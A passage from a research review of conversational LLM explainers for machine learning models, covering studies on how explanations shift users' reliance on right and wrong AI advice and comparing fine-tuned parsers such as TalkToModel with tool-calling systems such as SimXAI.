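| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 28.2% / 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 34.4% / 47.1% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 12.7% / 25.6% |

Even without explanations, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made participants more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers, and much less interested in asking a follow-up question in either case. Conversational explanations can only correct a user's mistake if the user keeps talking, and a satisfying first reply may end the conversation too early.

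*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that persuasive explanations increased people's reliance on the AI's wrong predictions at least as much as on its right ones, and did not improve average accuracy. Fewer people outperformed the AI when they read persuasive explanations than when they saw only its prediction.

Simpler wording doesn't necessarily make people more trusting. *Measuring the effect of non-expert language on explanation satisfaction and user trust* (Overeem, 2024) found no significant difference in trust or satisfaction between a conversational explanation system and a version of it adapted for non-experts.

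Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as stand-ins for laypeople to test fluent descriptions of SHAP scores for forecasts of a household's electricity use. The descriptions didn't improve the stand-ins' accuracy on any of five tasks, and they made them worse at noticing unreliable forecasts for unusual inputs. The study isn't evidence of how people behave, but it is a reason to run the experiment with people.

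### What can make people more critical

Conversation can also expose a system's limits. In the experiment with Theta, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, 213 million out of 430 million, made the share about half. People agreed with the wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. An explainer model that can be questioned has more chances to contradict itself. If fine-tuning makes its answers more consistent but no more accurate, users lose this warning sign.

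Sources also lowered agreement with wrong answers, from 78.2% to 68.2% when there was no explanation. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. For an explainer model, the equivalent of a source would be the SHAP table or the result of rerunning the classifier, and many users would probably ignore those as well.

Users can also ask an explainer model when the system fails, which they can't do with a heatmap, but it is unclear how often they would. In the loan experiment, people sent the GPT-4 chatbot 1,946 messages. About 40% were based on the suggested questions, which covered the current prediction and the influence of single features but not the system's error rate. Some participants asked the chatbot whether it considered the applicant creditworthy, but it could not give an independent second opinion because it got its information from the same system and had no other way to check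 the advice.

A small study with 16 people suggests that follow-up questions occasionally help. Before the Theta experiment, the same researchers had participants answer questions with ChatGPT, then try again with suggested prompts, including one asking why the answer might be wrong. Participants kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases and replaced a wrong answer with a right one in the other three.

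An explainer can also raise doubts without being asked. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates science and mathematics problems too hard for most of them, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Each group had 25 participants, and each participant judged eight answers.

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
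|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% |

People were least likely to accept wrong answers when given arguments on both sides, and they were still more likely to accept right answers than they were without any explanation. A good explainer should produce this pattern, but each figure for wrong answers is based on only about 100 judgements. The 11-percentage-point gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments has a margin of error of at least 14 points, so it could be due to chance.

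Palod and colleagues also conclude that one-sided explanations increase "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But by that definition, false trust was highest without an explanation (47.3%, compared with 43.9% for one-sided arguments). The share of wrong answers that people accepted supports their conclusion better, but only weakly.

Attempts to encourage reflection don't always work. He and colleagues expected people to think more critically if the chatbot compared the system's reasons with their own, but RSR was 0.26 with this comparison and 0.23 without it. A layperson who learns that the system gave more weight to credit history still can't judge from that whether it was right to do so. The Explanation Navigator was more successful, perhaps because it named a specific limit of the explanation people were viewing. However, it wasn't tested on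 whether people followed bad advice.

### Training an explainer to give warnings

The 60 heatmap conversations contain no misleading explanations, so new training data would have to include expert warnings about such explanations and the evidence for those warnings.

Suppose the heatmap is red over a cat's head. In one conversation, the context includes test results showing that covering the head barely changes the classifier's output, while covering the sofa reverses the label. When the user asks what the classifier relied on, the expert says that the heatmap is misleading here and that the sofa mattered more. In a matching conversation, covering the head reverses the label, and the expert says that the test supports the heatmap. Training on both conversations teaches the model to base its warning on the test result. Without the test results in the context, the model would get the same input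 in both cases and could only learn to give warnings at random.

The data should also include users asking whether to follow the system's recommendation. The expert could answer by reporting how often the system is wrong about similar applicants. If nobody has measured this, the expert should say so and suggest something the user can check, such as whether the application lists the right income. Some experts should bring up possible errors unprompted, because people who find an explanation satisfying may not ask.

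Warnings should appear only where the evidence justifies them. A model that learns to end every reply with a general caution would not help users tell good advice from bad. Users might ignore the caution, or become so wary that they reject correct advice too. The training conversations therefore also need to include confident replies about reliable explanations.

No published experiment appears to have trained an explainer model on such conversations and then measured reliance. A good test would compare four groups: one that gets only the AI's advice, and three that also get either an ordinary explainer, one that always warns, or one trained to warn when the evidence is weak. The always-warning group matters because general caution could raise RSR while lowering RAIR. Only the selective explainer has a good chance of raising both.

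Each participant should also see more wrong advice than in the loan experiment. If the advice were wrong on ten of 20 applications, and participants' first decisions were right 60% of the time, RSR would be based on about six decisions per person. A system that is wrong half the time would be less accurate than most real ones, so the results would show whether people can tell good advice from bad, but not how often they would follow bad advice in everyday use.

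## Is fine-tuning needed when a general model can call explanation tools?

An explainer model can give a justified warning about a heatmap only if software has tested that heatmap. Since at least 2022, researchers have built systems in which a language model interprets the user's question and separate programs, or tools, compute the answer. The first of these systems used language models fine-tuned for the job. Newer general models can often do it from a written description of each tool, so the benefit of fine-tuning is now less clear.

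### From question to answer in TalkToModel

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that answers questions about classifiers for tabular data. One classifier predicts diabetes from eight features, such as glucose and body mass index. A user might ask for the three most important features for people older than thirty-five.

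1. A small language model, the parser, translates the question into the command `filter age greater than 35 and topk 3`.
2. The software selects the patients over 35, runs an explanation method on their predictions and ranks the features.
3. It puts the result into a template, which is a fixed sentence with blanks. The user reads that, for patients over 35, the top three features are, for example, glucose, family history and BMI.

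The parser is a fine-tuned version of T5, an open model from Google, and training it requires no recorded conversations. The team wrote 687 question patterns with blanks for feature names and values. For each new dataset, the software fills in the blanks to produce 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and commands. When the parser writes a command, the software gives zero probability to any token that would break the rules of the command language, so the command always runs, even if it is the wrong one.

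TalkToModel also chooses the explanation method. It runs LIME in four settings as well as SHAP, and measures how much the classifier's output changes when it adds noise to the features that each method ranks highest:

$$\text{score}(m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|f(x) - f(x + \epsilon_n \odot m)\bigr|$$

Here $f(x)$ is the output for patient $x$, $\epsilon_n$ is random noise, and $m$ restricts the noise to the selected features. The software calculates this for the top feature, the top two, and so on up to half the features, and adds up the scores. If noise in glucose changes the output by 0.06 on average and noise in age changes it by 0.02, a method that ranks glucose first gets a higher score for the top feature than one that ranks age first. The selected explanations did better than LIME or SHAP alone on another faithfulness test, but that test also altered the top features and measured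 the effect, so it favoured explanations selected in this way.

The best parser produced exactly the right command for 64% to 77% of test questions, depending on the dataset. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that was given up to ten examples in its prompt, reached only 40% to 45%. Even the smallest T5, with about a hundredth of GPT-J's parameters, did better than GPT-J. When GPT-J got a command with a familiar structure wrong, the ten-example prompt had included the necessary operations over 70% of the time. The team concluded that GPT-J was probably not capable enough to learn from the examples, and noted that larger models might be. So fine-tuning clearly worked better than prompting in 2022, but the prompted model was weak by today's standards.

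### A user study about looking things up

In the user study, 45 health workers and 13 machine learning professionals answered five questions with TalkToModel and five with a dashboard that had similar functions.

| Group and measure | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers, questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Health workers, answers correct | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Professionals, questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
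| Professionals, answers correct | 62.5% | 100% |

The median time per question fell from 159 to 76 seconds, and 73% of the health workers would rather use TalkToModel than the dashboard in future.

These were large gains, but the questions were about facts that users could read off the reply, such as whether glucose was more important than age for patient 49. Almost half of the health workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions that required them to find the right tab, select a patient and rank the features. With TalkToModel, they only had to type a sentence. The study shows that TalkToModel made information easier to find, but users could answer every question correctly without knowing what "important" means here.

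### What InterroLang and XAgent added

*InterroLang* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extended TalkToModel to text classifiers, such as one that detects hate speech. Users can ask which words influenced a prediction, which small edit would make the classifier give a wrong answer, or which training examples are similar. If the parser finds a question ambiguous or incomplete, the system asks the user to clarify.

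InterroLang's best parser was also a small fine-tuned model. A version of BERT with 110 million parameters correctly parsed 79% to 84% of the questions that study participants typed, while GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters and 20 examples in its prompt, correctly parsed 67% to 73%.

InterroLang can also explain a prediction in free text. In a simulatability test, people who had seen such an explanation guessed the classifier's output correctly 95% of the time. But a separate language model writes these explanations from the input and the prediction, so they can reveal the prediction without describing the classifier. The test also had only six participants, four of whom were authors of the paper.

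The third system, *XAgent* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024), came a year later. It matches each question to a bank of paraphrased questions and offers the user the five closest ones if no match is good enough. The software fills in a template, and Llama 2 rewrites the result more naturally, with instructions not to add or omit anything. Llama 2 also answers questions about terminology without any tool. For these questions, the team preferred an inaccurate answer to none, which is risky for laypeople because they can't recognise the inaccurate ones. The paper includes no evaluation, and every new dataset needs its own templates.

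### Why templates are faithful but fail on follow-ups

A template's wording is fixed except for its blanks, so it can't reverse the sign of a SHAP score or add a plausible reason that no tool produced. In the study by Feustel and colleagues, experts rated template answers about SHAP far above a language model's for this kind of accuracy. But a template only reports the result of a command, and the command may not match the question.

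*SimXAI* gives an example from TalkToModel. A user asks what the classifier would predict if a patient's glucose were 50, and learns that the patient would probably not have diabetes. The user then asks, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel keeps glucose at 50, sets the patient's BMI to 105 and replies that the classifier predicts diabetes. The reply states both values and correctly reports the prediction for them, but a user who doesn't notice the BMI will believe that the classifier predicts diabetes at a glucose level of 105.

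TalkToModel has commands that refer back to earlier questions, but its designers had to anticipate how people would use them. In examples from *SimXAI*, InterroLang answered that a question about changing the prediction was outside its expertise, and XAgent didn't understand "Why?" after a loan decision. *SimXAI* chose these examples to show failures, so they can't be used to estimate how common such failures are.

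Fixed menus also influence what people ask. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, users of the two menu chatbots made about 14 requests each for explanations of how the prediction varies with a single feature. Users of the language model made fewer than four, and made more use of SHAP scores and explanations about changing the input. The team suspects that the menu's fixed order caused the difference.

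### The XAI Question Bank

Designers of these systems need to know what users will ask. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, introduced the XAI Question Bank, which *SimXAI*, XAgent and TalkToModel all use. They listed the questions that existing explanation methods could answer, then interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM about them and added questions that came up. A follow-up, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021), matches types of question to suitable explanation techniques.

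The original bank has nine categories, and *SimXAI* has a function for each. The examples below are invented.

| Category | Question from a loan applicant | What the function returns |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the system decide in general? | An explanation of its overall behaviour |
| Why | Why did I get this result? | The reasons for one prediction |
| Why not | Why didn't I get approval? | The reasons against the expected result |
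| What if | What if I borrowed $5,000 less? | The prediction for the changed application |
| How to be that | What would get me approved? | Changes that would reverse the prediction |
| How to still be this | What could change without affecting the result? | Changes that would leave the prediction the same |
| Input | What data did the system learn from? | A description of the data |
| Output | What does a score of 0.40 mean? | The meaning of the output |
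| Performance | How often is the system wrong? | A measure such as accuracy |

The other two functions return the prediction and describe the model.

Slack and colleagues found that TalkToModel's command language could express 30 of the question bank's 31 core questions. This is weak evidence that it could express laypeople's questions, because the bank's questions came first from what algorithms could answer and then from designers. For example, participants in the 2023 heatmap experiment often asked about explanation methods. None of *SimXAI*'s functions describes an explanation method, so its language model has to answer such questions from what it learned in training.

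### One general model instead of a parser and templates

A tool-calling model receives a description of each function along with the conversation. *Show Me How* (2025) uses such a system to explain to non-experts how an input would have to change to get a different result. The language model chooses an action and its inputs, the software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then either chooses another action or replies. In 2023, InterroLang's designers had proposed turning its operations into functions of this kind.

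*SimXAI* uses a single model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, to call explanation tools. All five members of its team had worked on XAgent or InterroLang. The model first decides whether it needs a tool. If so, it chooses one and takes the inputs from the question or the earlier conversation, or asks the user for them. It then puts the result into words. The team didn't fine-tune the model on explanation dialogues, but *SimXAI* still relies on earlier fine-tuning by the model's developers, who trained it to use tools.

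The team tested how often the model chose the right function.

| Test questions | Number | Right function |
|---|---|---|
| Single questions from existing datasets | 462 | 86% |
| Short conversations adapted from one of those datasets | 26 | 88% |
| Generated conversations about a sentiment classifier | 40 | 92.5% |
| Generated conversations about a heart rate predictor | 31 | 96% |

The team suggests that earlier messages help the model, since it scored higher in conversations than on single questions. The evidence is weak, because the questions differ between the tests and a score of 88% on 26 questions is compatible with a true accuracy from about 71% to 96%.

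GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, wrote all eight of the longer conversations. For some of them, its prompt described the 11 functions and included an instruction to write conversations that covered them all, so the questions in those conversations were bound to fit the functions. Five colleagues of the team gave the simulated users an average realism rating of 3.75 out of 5.

The scores also measure only whether the model chose the right function. In the glucose example, TalkToModel correctly recognised a what-if question but changed the wrong feature, and this test would have missed that error. TalkToModel's own parsing scores are stricter because they required the whole command to be right.

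### How faithfully it reports the results

To measure response faithfulness, the team wrote the correct function output for 71 questions by hand and judged whether the model's replies matched it. The scores were 93.6% for the sentiment classifier and 91.5% for the heart rate predictor. These scores don't fit the 40 and 31 questions in the two sets of conversations but would fit 44 and 43 correct replies out of 47, so either the sets had different sizes or the paper contains an error.

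The model chose the right function and reported its output faithfully about 87% of the time, if the scores are roughly right and the two kinds of error are independent. At that rate, a conversation with nine questions would have about a 70% chance of containing at least one error. That is too high for someone deciding whether to appeal a loan refusal, unless the system also shows the tool's output so they can check it.

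The team also had a language model judge whether replies were faithful, and it agreed with the human judgements about 90% of the time. But over 91% of the replies were faithful, so a judge that approved every reply would have agreed at least as often. The agreement rate therefore doesn't show whether the model caught the few unfaithful ones.

None of these scores measures method faithfulness, which would require tests on the explained model like those in Faithful Agentic XAI.

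### Replacing only the conversational part

The strongest evidence for *SimXAI* is a study with 30 laypeople recruited online. Each participant used both the original TalkToModel and a version in which *SimXAI* replaced the parser and templates but the diabetes classifier and explanation tools stayed the same. Participants answered nine questions with each version, and the order of the versions was random.

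| Measure | Original TalkToModel | With SimXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, of the questions answered | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Correct, counting "unable to answer" as wrong | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Turns in the conversation | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Minutes of chat | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Rating for keeping track of context (1–5) | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Participants who preferred it overall | 17% | 80% |

Each participant used both versions, so differences between people can't explain the result. The gain in accuracy is also far too large to be due to chance.

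In TalkToModel's original study, users answered 91.8% of questions correctly, compared with 59.0% in the new study. The participants were different, but the difference in questions probably matters more. Questions in the first study named the patient or group in full. The new study deliberately included follow-ups, which TalkToModel handles badly, such as asking what the prediction would be if "it" increased to some value. Real conversations contain many follow-ups, so the new questions are fairer in that respect, but the size of the gain over TalkToModel depends on how many follow-ups the researchers included.

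*SimXAI* also replaced a parser and templates with tool calling at the same time as it replaced an older, mostly smaller language model with a newer one. A newer model fine-tuned on TalkToModel's commands might have done just as well. The result shows that a builder can get a good conversational system without fine-tuning a model, but it doesn't rule out that fine-tuning would improve the system.

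### Four options for a builder

The table compares two options in which the builder doesn't fine-tune a model with two in which they do. Cells marked "measured" are based at least partly on an experiment, and the others are judgements.

| | Prompting with example dialogues | General model with tools | Fine-tuning on dialogues | Fine-tuning plus tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response faithfulness | Good only if the prompt contains the evidence | Measured: 92% to 94% of replies matched the tool output | Poor if training replies describe evidence missing from the context | Could be best, if training includes correct readings of tool output |
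| Misconceptions | Measured on other topics: more checking, no clear gain in test scores | Tools don't show what the user believes | Good if experts correct misconceptions in the data | As for dialogues alone, with evidence to support the correction |
| Cost | Low at first, but examples lengthen every prompt | Programming the functions and running them | Collecting, checking and training on dialogues | Highest, because it needs both |
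| Privacy | Depends on where the model runs | Measured in part: an 8-billion-parameter open model was good enough for simple questions | A small local model may be enough, but it can memorise details from private dialogues | As for dialogues alone |
| New explained model | Replace the background text | Measured in part: *SimXAI* worked with one set of function descriptions in two domains | May need new data if the dialogues describe one classifier | Connect the new model, and retrain only if the outputs look different |

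Only one of the experiments described here, by Zhang and colleagues, compared prompting with fine-tuning on dialogues, using LLaVA-1.5 and EMCEE. EMCEE did better, but neither model could call tools, and nobody checked whether their answers matched the heatmaps. Two expert conversations of average length add about 800 words to every prompt, which is practical with current models.

A hospital that can't send patient data to an outside company can run an open model on its own computers with any of the four options. Fine-tuning helps if the only model that fits on those computers is too weak without it. With every option, the system should tell users what happens to their data. Participants in the *SimXAI* study rated both versions low on this, at 2.3 and 2.6 out of 5.

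Tool calling has its clearest practical advantage when a builder adapts the system to a new classifier. To replace the diabetes classifier with one for loans, the builder connects the functions to the new classifier and can keep the function descriptions. With TalkToModel, the builder also has to generate new training pairs and fine-tune the parser again.

All the tool results reported here are for text and tables. A tool that explains the cat photo would return a heatmap, and the language model would have to read the heatmap correctly or receive scores for named regions instead. Users have discussed heatmaps with only one of these systems, EMCEE.

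### The case for fine-tuning

The best reason to fine-tune is to change how a model behaves in conversation, rather than to add knowledge. A tool can return the correct SHAP score, but it can't make the explainer model detect that a question about heat sensors is based on a misconception, or keep its answer short. A developer can request this behaviour in a prompt, but the prompt that Fichtel and colleagues used only made Llama 3.1 check understanding more often, and the model still didn't reliably adapt its explanations. Training on examples of experts adapting well might work better than an instruction, provided that the recordings contain enough of them.

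Fine-tuning can also make a small model good at a narrow task. The parsers in TalkToModel and InterroLang did better than prompted models many times their size, and the skill with tools of *SimXAI*'s model comes from earlier fine-tuning. A small model that runs on a clinic's own computer is cheap, fast and private. The most useful examples for training such a model would pair a tool's output with an expert's reply.

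### The case against

Newer general models can probably already explain LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM well, so they have much less to gain from fine-tuning than LLaVA-1.5 did. Much of EMCEE's gain probably came from learning the experts' style, which a newer model could pick up from a good prompt. Fine-tuning on a few dozen conversations could even make a strong model worse, by teaching it the experts' mistakes or their habit of treating every heatmap as reliable. The builder would also have to repeat the fine-tuning whenever a better base model came out.

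This argument rests mostly on general progress in language models. None of the studies here compares a model fine-tuned on explanation dialogues with a current general model that has the same tools, though such a comparison may exist elsewhere. *SimXAI* tested a single 8-billion-parameter model and left the effect of using a different model to future work.

A fair comparison would use four versions of one current model: one with tools and a short instruction, one with two expert conversations added to the prompt, one fine-tuned on expert dialogues that include tool outputs, and one fine-tuned on the same number of ordinary conversations. The last version would show whether the experts' behaviour matters or any extra training has the same effect. Each version should talk to laypeople who believe that red means warm, and the laypeople should then explain a new heatmap without help. The researchers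 should also run the comparison with a small model, because fine-tuning might make a small model usable even if it makes no difference to a large one.
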